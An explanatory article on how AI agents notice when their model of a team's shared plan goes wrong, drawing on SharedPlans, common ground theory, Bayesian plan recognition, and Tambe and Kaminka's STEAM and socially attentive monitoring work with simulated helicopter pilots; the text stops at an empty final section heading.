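# Detecting breakdowns in an AI's model of a human team's shared plan

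## What a shared plan is and how an agent's model of it goes wrong

An AI agent that works with people, whether a robot, a program in a simulator or an adviser on a screen, needs a model of what the group is trying to do and who is doing which part. Suppose a rescue team starts searching a damaged hospital from the east wing, with a robot that carries equipment. Ten minutes in, smoke fills the east corridor and the captain waves everyone over to the west wing, but nobody tells the robot. Its motors, sensors and route-finding all work, but it keeps hauling stretchers to the east door because its model of the plan is out of date.

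The rescuers' shared plan is the goals, steps and division of work that they believe they are carrying out together. The robot's plan model is its representation of that plan, and a breakdown is a state in which the model no longer matches the plan the team is following. AI researchers have studied such breakdowns since the 1990s, at first mostly in teams of programs, and have borrowed a good deal from psychologists who study how people keep track of one another.

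### What the members of a team share

SharedPlans is one of the main formal theories of shared plans. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended it from an earlier version for two agents. In the paper's running example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Under this theory, they have a collaborative plan if they mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner, meaning a set of actions that together amount to making it. Each must also intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed at their part, so Kate cannot plan to use the only pan while Dan needs it. For each part, some person or subgroup must also have a plan to carry it out.

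Much of this may be missing at any given moment. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the pair may not have decided who does what. Grosz and Kraus call such plans partial and treat them as normal, because people plan and act at the same time, hold some false beliefs, and work in a changing world. Some details can stay missing. Kate never needs to know how Dan makes lasagna, although both must know how they will make the dessert. So a gap in an agent's model of the plan is not in itself a breakdown. A robot's model may lack the next room to be searched because the firefighters haven't chosen it yet. The robot at the east door has a worse problem, because its model gives the wrong location for the team.

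Grosz and Kraus offer their theory as a specification for designing agents and do not claim that it fully describes how humans collaborate. The theory also lacks some guidance that a designer would want. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, point out that it requires collaborators to verify that their intentions do not conflict but does not specify how.

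Psychologists who study teams use a broader notion, the shared mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, describes it as team members' similar understanding of the task and of one another's roles, which lets them predict what their teammates will need and do. Early work divided this knowledge into as many as four parts (the task, the equipment, the teammates, and the way the team interacts), but later studies often use only a task model and a team model. The review treats mental models as long-term knowledge, separate from awareness of the present situation, though many studies blur the two. The distinction matters here because the robot and the firefighters may have trained on the same drills and have excellent shared mental models of how to search a building, yet still disagree about which wing they are searching this afternoon.

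Common ground is closer to the moment. Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, defines it through a shared basis, such as a scene that everyone is looking at or an agreement that everyone has made. A proposition is common ground for a group when three conditions hold:

1. every member has information that the basis holds;
2. the basis indicates to every member that every member has this information;
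3. the basis indicates to the members that the proposition is true.

The captain's wave is such a basis for the firefighters, who saw it and saw each other see it. The robot was facing the other way, so it does not meet the first condition. If it later works out the move by watching people leave, its plan model is correct again. But the west wing is still not common ground between robot and team, because the firefighters have no sign that the robot knows about the move. The captain may well send someone back to fetch the robot.

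Clark also explains why breakdowns can last. He imagines himself on a beach with his son, looking at a shell that he takes to be a snail shell and his son takes to be a conch. Each believes that they agree. They discover the error only when Clark asks about the snail shell and his son replies, "What snail shell?" Until then, Clark argues, only an omniscient being could know that the two had no mutual belief, while each of them acts on his own belief about what they share. An agent on a team likewise cannot inspect a breakdown directly. It has to rely on a mismatch signal, which is an observation, like the son's question, that its current plan model explains badly.

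Clark and Brennan (1991) hold in *Grounding in communication* that people who act together must update their common ground moment by moment. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) go further in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, defining common ground as a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing mutual understanding. For an agent, repair includes anything that brings the plan models back into agreement, whether it asks a question, shares information, updates its own model without saying so, or makes a new plan.

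### Four ways for a plan model to fail

*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) describes an imagined air-defence scenario in which a human operator and a software agent watch an airspace together. The agent plans to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one, track 313, but the operator wants the friendly aircraft on patrol. Several faults could cause this disagreement.

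The agent may have missed a change, as the robot at the east door did. In one version, the team's new tactics are to ignore potential threats that are not heading for friendly forces, but the agent's knowledge still reflects an older doctrine of identifying an aircraft whenever an intercept is possible.

An agent can also notice a change and misread it. In another version, the operator orders the patrol because track 313 is already a target and should soon be out of action. An agent that sees only the patrol order may conclude that track 313 is not hostile. This error is harder to catch than missing the change altogether, because the agent's actions now partly fit what the operator asked for.

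Sometimes the agent has the right plan but is wrong about who is doing which part. Suppose the robot does learn about the west wing, follows the team there, and brings the cutting tools to the firefighter who used them in the east wing, although she has since swapped jobs with a colleague. In SharedPlans terms, the recipe is the same but a different person has taken on one of its steps. This error shows up in small clues, such as a tool that nobody takes or two people at a job where the model expects one. Watching where the team as a whole is going will not reveal it.

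Finally, the team may be doing something for which the agent has no description. The robot's designers may have given it plans for searching a wing and evacuating a building, but none for shoring up a wall so that a second crew can get through. Better sensors will not help with this. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for agents that learn from human feedback, which have to recognise when their representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach them.

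Language models loosen that limit because they can propose explanations of unfamiliar behaviour that no designer wrote down in advance. Mirsky and colleagues caution that someone or something must still validate these explanations. They also note that a model may give a plausible account of a person's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. Language models have done well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, but their performance varies with the wording of the task. A good score on separate questions also does not show that a model can follow a partner through an hour of work.

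According to Mirsky and colleagues, a plan model needs to record whose belief each entry represents, what supports it, and whether it is still current. Wray and colleagues hypothesize that a similar separation would help. Their agent would keep one model of what it knows itself (Me), one of what a teammate probably knows (They), and one of what it takes to be common ground between them (We). The idea is appealing in the hospital case because a robot with a single undivided model has nowhere to record that the captain believes the robot already knows about the west wing.

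### Being told and finding out

An agent can learn of a change by being notified or by looking for it. Grosz and Kraus (1999), in *The Evolution of Sharedplans*, called these passive and active monitoring, and Kaminka and Tambe adopted the distinction. Passive monitoring usually means receiving messages. Active monitoring means observing teammates and inferring what the observations do not show directly. Researchers generally regard passive monitoring as requiring fewer resources but being less reliable.

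People can monitor a joint activity passively because anyone who means to abandon it is obliged to tell the others. Klein and colleagues call this usually tacit agreement the "Basic Compact". The theory of joint intentions likewise ties communication to members' commitments to each other, and Tambe used it in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* to build a system for teams of simulated pilots. The compact can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. A radio may drop a message, the captain may assume that the robot saw the wave, or people under pressure may not think to explain themselves to a machine. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, start from the premise that a system watching a deployed team often cannot rely on the members to report their state.

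Active monitoring depends on plan recognition, which *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003) defines as identifying an agent's plans from observations of its actions. The usual method compares the observed actions with a plan library, a list of possible plans. Goldman, Geib and Miller, for instance, assume that agents have a library of recipes for achieving their goals, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones. The recogniser keeps the plans that fit the observed actions and drops or downgrades the rest. Often several plans remain. A firefighter on the central staircase could be heading for either wing, and the robot cannot tell which from seeing her there.

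Dropped plans are hard for this method to detect because someone who abandons a plan may leave no trail of actions, only a missing next step. A recogniser that cannot detect that a search has been called off will keep predicting that it will resume. In 2003 Geib and Goldman called the recognition of abandoned plans an open problem and a significant obstacle to using plan recognition in real systems, and they offered a solution based on revising a probabilistic model. A missing step can still be informative. Klein and colleagues note that people who share a script can read meaning into something that does not happen. For example, if the old plan called for someone to collect the stretchers from the east door and nobody comes, the plan may have changed.

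Watching teammates can also cause errors. Klein and colleagues retell an example in which Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he does not know the way. If he sees her turn down a lot of side streets, he may wrongly conclude that she is lost and leave the convoy, and Alice will then circle back to look for him. Kaminka and Tambe also stress that no agent has the bandwidth or computing power to monitor every teammate fully all the time, so it must choose whom to watch.

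### A worked example

An agent can use probability to weigh such observations. Suppose the hospital robot initially assigns a 5% probability to the team having moved to the west wing and 95% to the team still searching the east wing. Firefighters searching the east wing sometimes go west, perhaps to fetch equipment, so suppose one sighting in ten shows someone heading west under the old plan, and seven in ten under the new one. Each westward sighting is then seven times as likely under the new plan as under the old one.

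Under Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The robot starts with odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, for the new plan. One westward sighting brings them to 7 to 19, a probability of 7/(7 + 19), or about 27%. A second brings them to 49 to 19, or about 72%. After a third, the odds are 343 to 19, and the robot should give the new plan a probability of about 95%.

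The result depends on the starting probability and on the sightings being independent. If the robot had initially given the new plan a 1% chance instead of 5%, the same three sightings would have raised it to only about 78%. If three firefighters walk west together because one of them needs help with a generator, the robot has in effect made a single observation, and its estimate should be near 27% rather than 95%. People on a team tend to move together, so an agent that treats each person's movement as separate evidence will be overconfident.

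If the robot's library doesn't contain the west-wing search, the robot can't infer that plan, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the plans in the library. If the east-wing search is the only one, the robot remains certain of it no matter how many people walk west. If the library also contains a plan to leave the building by the west exit, the robot will misread the west-wing search as that plan, grow confident of it, and may begin packing up.

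The robot can still check how probable its observations are under the plans it knows. Under the east-wing plan, three westward sightings in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,000, while three eastward ones have a probability of about 73%. The robot can therefore tell that something is wrong, but not what. Kaminka and Tambe report that people watching their simulated teams likewise saw quickly that a team's coordination had broken down, but didn't know what the new plan was. Any long sequence of observations is improbable in its exact details, even when nothing is wrong, so the agent has to compare what it sees with what the plan usually produces. If its observations are much less probable than usual under every plan it knows, asking a teammate makes more sense than choosing the closest match in its plan library.

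### Late detection and false alarms

How sure should the robot be before it acts? Suppose it gets three sightings, each of someone going either east or west, and raises an alarm as soon as its probability for the new plan passes some threshold. An eastward sighting lowers that probability, since it is three times as likely under the old plan as under the new one. The figures above give the following results.

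| Alarm threshold | Real changes caught within three sightings | Alarms that are correct | Chance of a false alarm if the plan has not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 29% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 72% | 1% |
| 90% | 34% | 95% | 0.1% |

A detector's recall is the share of real breakdowns that raise an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The cautious robot, with its threshold at 90%, is nearly always right when it raises an alarm, but it misses two in three changes. With more sightings it would catch most of those too, so its main drawback is detection delay, the time between the change of plan and the alarm. The robot with the low threshold is quick, but about seven in ten of its alarms are false, partly because changes are rare in this example. With a 5% base rate, false alarms outnumber true ones even when the false-alarm rate is modest.

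The best threshold depends on what the robot does with an alarm. If it asks "Are we still on the east wing?" over the radio, a false alarm takes only a few seconds of somebody's attention, so the low threshold seems sensible, though the firefighters may stop answering if the robot asks too often. If it abandons the east door without asking, a false alarm could leave a casualty without a stretcher.

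Kaminka and Tambe proved a version of this trade-off for a single team member that watches the others. When its observations fit several interpretations, always picking the one on which the team members agree most means it never raises a false alarm but may miss real failures. If it always picks the interpretation with the most disagreement, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms. No fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement can avoid both errors. These guarantees hold only if the plan each member is really following is among the candidates the observer considers. Designers can ensure this for a team of programs, but it is a much stronger assumption for people, who improvise.

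### What studies measure

Some studies score the detector itself on precision, recall and delay, which requires knowing when the plan changed. That is simple if the experimenters script the change, but harder if a human team drifts from one plan to another over several minutes without announcing it. Someone then has to review the recording and decide when the old plan ended, and two people may choose different moments.

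Other studies measure how far the members' models agree. The usual way, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, is to question members separately and count the answers that match. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since, as the psychologist Nancy Cooke put it, "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Some measures test what each member knows about the others' jobs, which is directly relevant to a robot that has lost track of the division of work. In others, members report how well they think they understand one another. Clark and his son would have reported understanding each other well, even though few of their answers would have matched.

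These methods have known weaknesses. Researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and asking can change a person's model. For example, being asked "Which wing are you searching?" may be the first hint a person gets that the answer is in doubt. Some simulations pause partway through to question participants, which at least records their beliefs close to the moment that matters. The review also found that many experiments described as studying shared mental models never measure them. One treated having shared displays as the same thing as having a shared model of the task.

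The remaining kind of measure is team performance, such as casualties found, time taken and errors made. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, which the review cites, teams tended to perform better when their members had more similar models of both the task and the team. But those were human teams, and the correlation does not show that an agent that detects breakdowns will improve a team's performance. Performance also depends on many other things. The firefighters may do well because one of them quietly fetches the stretchers that the robot left at the wrong door. A robot that stops them every two minutes to confirm the plan could increase agreement but slow the search.

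## Simulated helicopter pilots that tell and watch their teammates

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California wrote programs that flew helicopters in a military training simulator. Each pilot was a separate program, and a company had up to eight pilots. On a typical attack mission, the company flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts went ahead to look for the enemy. When a scout radioed back, the others moved up and attacked. Human pilots specified the missions, but all the teammates in these studies were programs.

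Tambe recorded several failures in exercises in 1995 and 1996. After one battle ended abnormally, the commander flew home alone and left its company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from its scout, which had crashed into a hillside. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to evade but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it. In an extreme case, a whole company ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that its mission could not continue.

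The pilots had coordination rules, but each covered only one situation. For example, a scout that finished its work would inform the pilots behind it, but this rule didn't help if the scout never finished. At first, Tambe's group wrote more such rules, but they could add each one only after seeing the failure it was meant to prevent. New failures kept appearing as the missions grew more complex, and the rules were hard to reuse in other simulations.

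### The duty to tell

Tambe turned instead to the theory of joint intentions, which Cohen, Levesque and colleagues had developed around 1990. Under this theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal when three conditions hold:

1. the members mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal;
2. they mutually know that they all want to reach it;
3. they mutually believe that each of them will hold it as a "weak goal" until they all know that they have reached it, cannot reach it or no longer have a reason to.

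A member with a weak goal either is still pursuing the goal in the ordinary way or has privately discovered that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and has committed itself to making this mutually known. A member may therefore stop pursuing a goal on its own, but it must tell its teammates. The commander that flew home may have been right that the fight was over, but under this theory it should not have left before the company knew.

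Tambe's system, STEAM, encoded the theory in 283 general rules that each pilot had in addition to its knowledge of flying and fighting. The plan library marked some steps, such as engaging the enemy, as team plans and others, such as hiding behind a hill, as individual ones. As in SharedPlans, the pilots had to agree on each team step as well as the overall mission.

Each pilot kept a private record of its own beliefs and a separate record of what it thought the team mutually believed, similar to the Me and We models that Wray and colleagues later proposed. It could end a team plan only by updating the team record. If it learned a reason to end the plan that was not yet in the team record, it considered broadcasting it. For example, a pilot that spotted an enemy tank on the way home would announce that the current flight plan was over. It would also give the tank's position and direction,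 which its teammates needed for the next step, evading the tank.

Starting a team plan required a similar exchange. The leader proposed the plan, the others confirmed in turn, and nobody began until everyone had answered. This addressed another recorded failure, in which one pilot processed its orders early and flew off to battle while its teammates stayed at the base.

A duty to tell does not help when the scout has crashed and can no longer communicate. STEAM therefore also recorded how each team plan depended on its members' roles. The plan to wait at the holding point needed both a scout and pilots waiting for it, whereas the company could keep fighting as long as any one member could. A pilot that saw the scout destroyed could infer that the waiting plan had failed. The company would then look for a replacement with the right abilities and no other critical job, and if it found none,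 it would fly home.

### When a message is worth sending

A pilot that announced the start and end of every team plan would clog the radio and could endanger the team in hostile territory. The theory of joint intentions requires mutual belief but doesn't require messages, so a pilot can stay silent if its teammates probably already know that a plan has started or ended.

STEAM makes this choice by comparing expected costs. Suppose that a pilot learns that a team plan has ended. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending the plan together, Cc the cost of sending a message, Cmt the cost of miscoordination if some teammates don't know, and τ the probability that they don't. If the pilot speaks, and the message gets through, the team receives B − Cc. If the pilot stays silent, the team receives B when everyone already knows and B − Cmt when someone does not, which averages out at B − τ × Cmt.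 The pilot should therefore speak when

τ × Cmt > Cc.

For instance, if the penalty is 2 units for sending a message and 100 for miscoordination, the pilot should speak whenever there is more than a 2% chance that a teammate doesn't know. If the penalty for miscoordination is only 10, the chance must exceed 20%. The real system rated each quantity only as low, medium or high, and the designers supplied the penalties.

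In clear weather, STEAM's pilots announced enemy tanks, because a teammate that missed one could be in serious trouble. They did not announce reaching a way-point, a set position on their route, because their teammates could probably see it too and little would go wrong if one noticed late. In poor visibility, they announced way-points as well.

A pilot sometimes cannot be sure that what it has seen ends the plan. A distant tank, for example, may be no threat. STEAM therefore assigns a nuisance cost to calling off the flight for nothing, weights it by the probability that the pilot is wrong, and adds it to the cost of the message. It also lets the pilot report a possible threat without calling off the plan.

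Tambe tested the rule on a company of four pilots under six sets of conditions, varying factors such as visibility and how much harm radio traffic could do. The "balanced" company used the full rule, the "cautious" one always communicated, and the "reckless" one communicated only when miscoordination would do great harm. The balanced and cautious companies completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious one sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious company's simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless company got stuck on the way to the battle even under normal conditions, because a pilot withheld a message that the others needed.

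The reckless team did succeed in one test with transport helicopters, using only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the balanced team coped but the reckless team did not. A team that says little can succeed as long as events follow the plan, so a smooth run is poor evidence that it communicates enough.

STEAM addressed all nine of the failures Tambe listed from the earlier exercises, but those failures had also motivated its design. Stronger evidence comes from about ten large exercises in which expert human pilots evaluated teams using STEAM favourably. The transport team reused all 283 rules and added none for coordination. A team of simulated soccer players could use only 110 of them, partly because the players could not recognise a teammate's failure, such as an incomplete pass.

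The rule does not show how far a team using it falls short of the best possible communication. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) addressed that question in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, using a general mathematical model of teams. They derived a criterion for optimal communication and compared two versions of joint intentions with the optimal policy.

### Two failures that messages did not prevent

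In *I’m OK, You’re OK, We’re OK*, Kaminka and Tambe report that the teamwork model prevented many failures but "is not sufficient". They illustrate this with two incidents, each involving a scout and two attackers.

In the first incident, all three pilots were to fly to a way-point, where the attackers would land while the scout flew on. One attacker did not detect the way-point because its sensor failed, so it kept flying forward with the scout while the other attacker landed.

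This exposes a weakness in STEAM's rule for selective communication, which estimates whether teammates already know something by assuming that pilots in the same place can sense the same things. In clear weather the rule therefore favours not announcing a way-point, and a pilot with a broken sensor doesn't know to ask about it.

In the other incident, all the pilots found the way-point and the scout went on to locate the enemy. It radioed the attackers to join it, as required, but one of them never received the message. That attacker stayed behind indefinitely while the other two carried on with the mission.

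Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter and soccer simulations. The agents involved never noticed the failure, let alone corrected it. Each agent took its teammates' silence as a sign that they were still working together. Constant communication was impractical because the pilots were in hostile territory, the extra message traffic would have been too heavy, and in some cases the radio had broken.

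### Comparing teammates with one another

Kaminka and Tambe had the pilots watch one another, a method they called socially attentive monitoring. Ordinary monitoring checks whether an agent is making progress towards its goal, while socially attentive monitoring checks whether teammates are still in the relationship that their teamwork requires. For example, noticing that two cars in a convoy have turned in different directions is easier than verifying each driver's route.

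The pilots in the incidents above had four main team plans, and each one called for visible behaviour from the attackers and the scout.

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route (F) | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the way-point (W) | Land | Flies ahead |
| Halt on orders from headquarters (H) | Land | Lands |
| Join the scout (J) | Fly | Lands |

Suppose all three pilots have detected the way-point and correctly switched to W, and one attacker is monitoring the team. This monitor first works out which plans could explain each teammate's actions. The scout is in the air, which fits F or W. The other attacker is on the ground, which fits W or H. The monitor knows its own plan is W.

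The monitor then combines these possibilities into hypotheses about the whole team. Two possible plans for the scout and two for the other attacker give four hypotheses. It ranks them by coherence, which Kaminka and Tambe define as the number of agents divided by the number of distinct plans.

| Scout, monitor, other attacker | Distinct plans | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| W, W, W | 1 | 3 |
| W, W, H | 2 | 3/2 |
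| F, W, W | 2 | 3/2 |
| F, W, H | 3 | 1 |

The monitor chooses the most coherent hypothesis, W,W,W, and breaks any ties at random. Kaminka and Tambe reason that teammates are trying to work together, so agreement should be more common than disagreement. Doctors and mechanics often reason similarly when they look for one fault that explains all the symptoms.

Finally, the monitor checks whether the chosen hypothesis contains a disagreement about a team plan. It starts with the broadest plan, carrying out the mission, and works down to more specific ones. It stops at individual plans, which may properly differ between teammates. Under W, for instance, the scout should fly while the attackers sit on the ground. In this example all three agree on W, so the monitor raises no alarm.

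The attacker with the broken sensor is still following F when it sees the other attacker on the ground. Landing fits W or H but not F, so every hypothesis the faulty pilot can form contains a disagreement. The landing is a mismatch signal that lets this pilot detect the breakdown, even though its own plan model is the one that is wrong.

### Finding the cause

The pilot next tries to explain the disagreement by comparing beliefs. It cannot read its teammate's beliefs directly, but it knows the conditions under which each plan starts and stops. A pilot stops flying the route if it detects the way-point, sees the enemy or receives an order to halt. The faulty attacker is still flying, and it knows that it holds these beliefs:

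- it has not reached the way-point;
- it has not seen the enemy;
- it has not received an order to halt.

Suppose the pilot correctly guesses that its teammate has switched to W. Pilots start W when they detect the way-point and end it when the scout calls. The teammate must therefore believe that it has reached the way-point and has not yet heard from the scout. The two pilots' beliefs contradict each other only about whether they have reached the way-point, so the diagnosis is that contradiction.

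The faulty pilot can then repair its plan model silently, by accepting that the team has reached the way-point and then landing, or it can raise the disagreement with its teammate. Silent repair is faster, but Kaminka and Tambe warn that if two pilots each notice the disagreement and adopt the other's plan, they can end up swapping plans back and forth.

The diagnosis also depends on the guess about the teammate's plan. A pilot that has landed could equally be following H. If the faulty attacker had guessed H, the same reasoning would have led it to conclude that it had missed an order from headquarters, though it would still have been right that the team had split.

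### The lost message in five versions

Kaminka and Tambe worked through every possible outcome of the radio incident, with the scout as monitor. In normal operation all three pilots switch from W to J when the scout reports the enemy. A pilot that misses the message stays on W.

| What happened | Actual plans (attacker 1, attacker 2, scout) | Scout's hypothesis | Alarm | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
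| Both attackers get the message | J, J, J | J, J, J | No | Not needed |
| Attacker 1 misses it | W, J, J | W, J, J | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker 2 misses it | J, W, J | J, W, J | Yes | Yes |
| Neither gets it | W, W, J | H, H, J | Yes | No |
| The scout never finds the enemy | W, W, W | W, W, W | No | Not needed |

The scout detected all three breakdowns and raised no false alarms. When neither attacker received the message, however, its diagnosis was wrong. It saw two helicopters on the ground, which fitted W and H equally well, and picked H at random, but the attackers were on W. The alarm was still correct because neither W nor H matches J. Kaminka and Tambe found throughout their tests that a wrong hypothesis could be enough to detect a failure but never enough to explain it.

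The last row shows a different limit. The scout is searching for an enemy it will never find, and the team is making no progress, but all three pilots agree on what they are doing. A monitor that only compares teammates cannot detect an error they all share, so the team still needs a way to check its progress.

### What one monitor can guarantee

The way-point incident is harder because the scout flies under both F and W. Each of the three pilots can detect the way-point or miss it, which makes eight combinations. The team stays in agreement in two of them, when everyone detects the way-point or everyone misses it, and the other six are breakdowns.

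With one attacker as the monitor, choosing the most coherent hypothesis caught four of the six breakdowns and produced no false alarms. It missed the case in which both attackers failed to see the way-point and the case in which only the scout failed to see it. In both cases, the monitor saw the scout flying and assumed that it was following the same plan as the attackers.

Kaminka and Tambe then had the monitor choose the least coherent hypothesis instead. It caught all six breakdowns but raised false alarms in both cases where the team agreed.

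These results are an example of the trade-off between missed breakdowns and false alarms that Kaminka and Tambe proved for a single monitor. Their first two theorems establish that choosing the most coherent hypothesis is sound (every alarm is correct) and that choosing the least coherent one is complete (every breakdown raises an alarm). Both theorems require that the plans the monitor considers include each member's true plan, and that the team be "simple", meaning that all its members take part in every team plan and no subteam has a team plan of its own.

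If everyone is following the same plan, the true hypothesis has the highest possible coherence. A monitor that selects the most coherent hypothesis will choose either that one or another in which everyone agrees, so it cannot raise a false alarm. If the team has split, the true hypothesis contains a disagreement. A monitor that selects the least coherent hypothesis will choose either that one or another at least as incoherent, so it cannot miss the breakdown.

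The third theorem, that no fixed rule based on coherence alone can achieve both, also has a short proof. Suppose a teammate would behave identically under the monitor's plan and another plan. The monitor has the same observations and hypotheses in either case, so a fixed rule must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A better coherence ranking would not help, because the observations don't show which plan the teammate is following.

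The monitor can, however, ask its teammates. Kaminka and Tambe propose that it keep both the most and the least coherent hypotheses. It can then be certain that there is a breakdown if both contain a disagreement, and that there is none if neither does. It needs to check with its teammates only when just one of the hypotheses contains a disagreement. This happened in four of the eight cases in the way-point incident, whereas a monitor using only the least coherent hypothesis would have had to check all eight.

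### What several monitors can guarantee

When Kaminka and Tambe made the scout the monitor instead, it caught all six breakdowns without a false alarm, using only the most coherent hypothesis. The attackers do different things under F and W, so the scout can tell from their behaviour whether they share its plan, which one attacker alone could not do.

This led to the fourth theorem, under which detection can be both sound and complete when every team member monitors. The theorem relies on key agents. A team member is a key agent for two plans if its teammates can always tell from its behaviour which of the two it is following. For example, the attackers are key agents for F and W, and the scout is one for W and H.

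The theorem requires the team to be simple and every pilot to consider the true plan of each teammate it watches. Every pair of team plans must have at least one key agent, and all members must watch the key agents. Each member chooses the most coherent hypothesis, so it doesn't need to keep a second one or ask for confirmation.

To see why this works, suppose some pilots are following plan P and others plan Q. If the key agent for those plans is following P, the pilots on Q will see behaviour that does not fit their plan, and the reverse holds if it is following Q. If it is following some third plan, its behaviour cannot fit both P and Q, so at least one group will notice. Since nobody raises false alarms, an alarm from any one pilot is enough to detect the disagreement.

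The helicopter team meets the requirement for key agents, because any two rows in the table of team plans above differ in what the attackers do, what the scout does, or both. Kaminka and Tambe argue that many teams could meet it, because teammates usually have different roles, which tend to look different from outside.

The guarantee is that somebody will notice, but that person may not be the pilot who is wrong. When both attackers fly past the way-point, only the scout, the one pilot whose sensor worked, can tell that the team has split. The scout still has to tell the others, and a vote would not settle who is right, since two of the three pilots are mistaken.

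If no key agent exists for some pair of plans, two pilots can follow different plans while each believes that the other agrees. Designers can look for such "risky points" in advance and require pilots to send a message there, whatever they appear to be doing. Pilots can then use messages where the plans look the same and rely on watching their teammates elsewhere.

Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge that the theorem makes a strong assumption, that every pilot can watch the key agents. Their tests are also small. They enumerated the possible outcomes of two incidents and counted each one once, so catching four of six breakdowns is not an estimate of how many a monitor would catch in ordinary missions. Most of the support for their method comes from the proofs, which hold only when their conditions are met.

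### Splits that are part of the plan

Teammates sometimes agree to do different things, and then the comparison must be reversed. In one manoeuvre, the helicopters take turns to rise from behind a hill and shoot, so two pilots following the same plan at the same moment is a sign of failure. The results for a single monitor are also reversed, so choosing the most coherent hypothesis is complete and choosing the least coherent one is sound. The result for distributed monitoring is harder to carry over because it depends on spotting differences.

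A pilot can also agree with the team plan but fail at its own part. One pilot did not process its orders correctly and hovered above the base while its teammates flew off. All the pilots had the same team plan, so comparing plans did not reveal the problem. The pilot detected it by comparing itself with a teammate in the same role, which was moving forward. Kaminka and Tambe had less confidence in this check, because a designer must decide for each task how much two pilots' behaviour may differ, and some alarms are false.

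### How long a disagreement lasts

Even a healthy team disagrees briefly when it changes plans, because one member usually switches first. Kaminka and Tambe therefore measured the average time to agreement for their simulated soccer players, from when any player selects a new team plan until all of them are on the same plan again. They calculated this after each game from records of what the players had been doing, so there was no uncertainty about anyone's plan.

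They compared the 1997 and 1998 versions of their team against the same opponent, with and without communication. Each game lasted 6,000 time steps. The figures below are averages for groups of three players.

| Group | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalies | 32.8 steps | 5.8 steps |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 steps | 6.8 steps |
| 1998 goalies | 13.3 steps | 3.7 steps |
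| 1998 defenders | 13.0 steps | 4.0 steps |

Communication sped up agreement in every group, but the 1998 team depended on it much less than the 1997 team did. Kaminka and Tambe attribute this to the 1998 players' better awareness of the game, which let them choose the right plan without hearing from one another. The scores fit that explanation. Without communication, the 1997 team's average losing margin rose from 3.4 goals to 4.4, a statistically significant difference. The 1998 team's margin rose from 1.5 to 2.1, which was not significant.

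So faster agreement did not always clearly improve the result. If each member can see what the situation requires, a team may recover from a disagreement before it does much harm.

### Listening to a team from outside

A monitor may not be able to see the team it is meant to watch. Kaminka and colleagues built OVERSEER to follow a team by overhearing the routine messages its members sent one another. The team consisted of 11 to 20 programs, including helicopter pilots and a route planner, which carried out a simulated evacuation of civilians. The programs ran on computers in different parts of the United States, and the human operators sometimes resorted to frantic phone calls to find out whether everything was working.

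If all 11 programs had reported regularly to the monitor, they would have sent about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Reporting only changes would have taken about 2,000 messages, and the researchers would have had to modify programs that other laboratories had already installed. The team already sent about 100 messages for routine coordination through STEAM. The monitor could listen to these without requiring any extra messages, but there was only about one for every 20 changes in what the programs were doing.

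Between messages, OVERSEER used probabilities to estimate the team's progress. It assumed that each step had a known average duration and that the chance of the step ending in the next moment did not depend on how long it had already lasted. It treated any message that a step had begun or ended as certain.

At first it followed each program separately, and it was right less than 4% of the time. Some programs rarely sent messages, and the actual length of a step varied widely, so the estimates soon became inaccurate.

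Kaminka and colleagues then had OVERSEER use what they knew about the team. If one transport helicopter announced that it was starting its part of the landing, OVERSEER inferred that the other transports were starting too and that the escorts had begun their own part. If somebody always announced the end of a flight and nobody had done so yet, it inferred that the team was still flying.

If a team always announces the end of a flight, silence can be strong evidence that the flight is still under way. Suppose a flight lasts a minute on average. Based on duration alone, the chance that it is over after a minute is 63%. If the monitor hears every message and has heard no announcement by then, the chance is zero. If the monitor misses one message in ten, the chance is about 15% by Bayes' rule.

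With all these methods combined, OVERSEER's most likely hypothesis was correct 84% of the time on average, ranging from 72% to 97% across runs. Five people who were new to the task averaged about 60%. Kaminka, the one expert, did better than OVERSEER in one of three runs and worse in the other two. When the researchers hid a random 10% of the messages from OVERSEER, its accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points in two runs and by slightly more than ten in a third.

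These figures measure how well OVERSEER followed a team's progress, not how well it detected breakdowns. To handle many programs quickly, it used a single model for the whole team and assumed that its members agreed on their team plans, so it could not represent one member following a different team plan from the rest. Kaminka and colleagues say that a few extra checks would let it detect many such disagreements, but they did not measure how many.

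OVERSEER had learned from successful runs which messages to expect, and its predictions were less useful in two runs in which more of the programs crashed or stopped responding. Assuming that teammates agree can make a monitor accurate most of the time while hiding the cases in which an accurate plan model matters most.

### Teammates without a plan library

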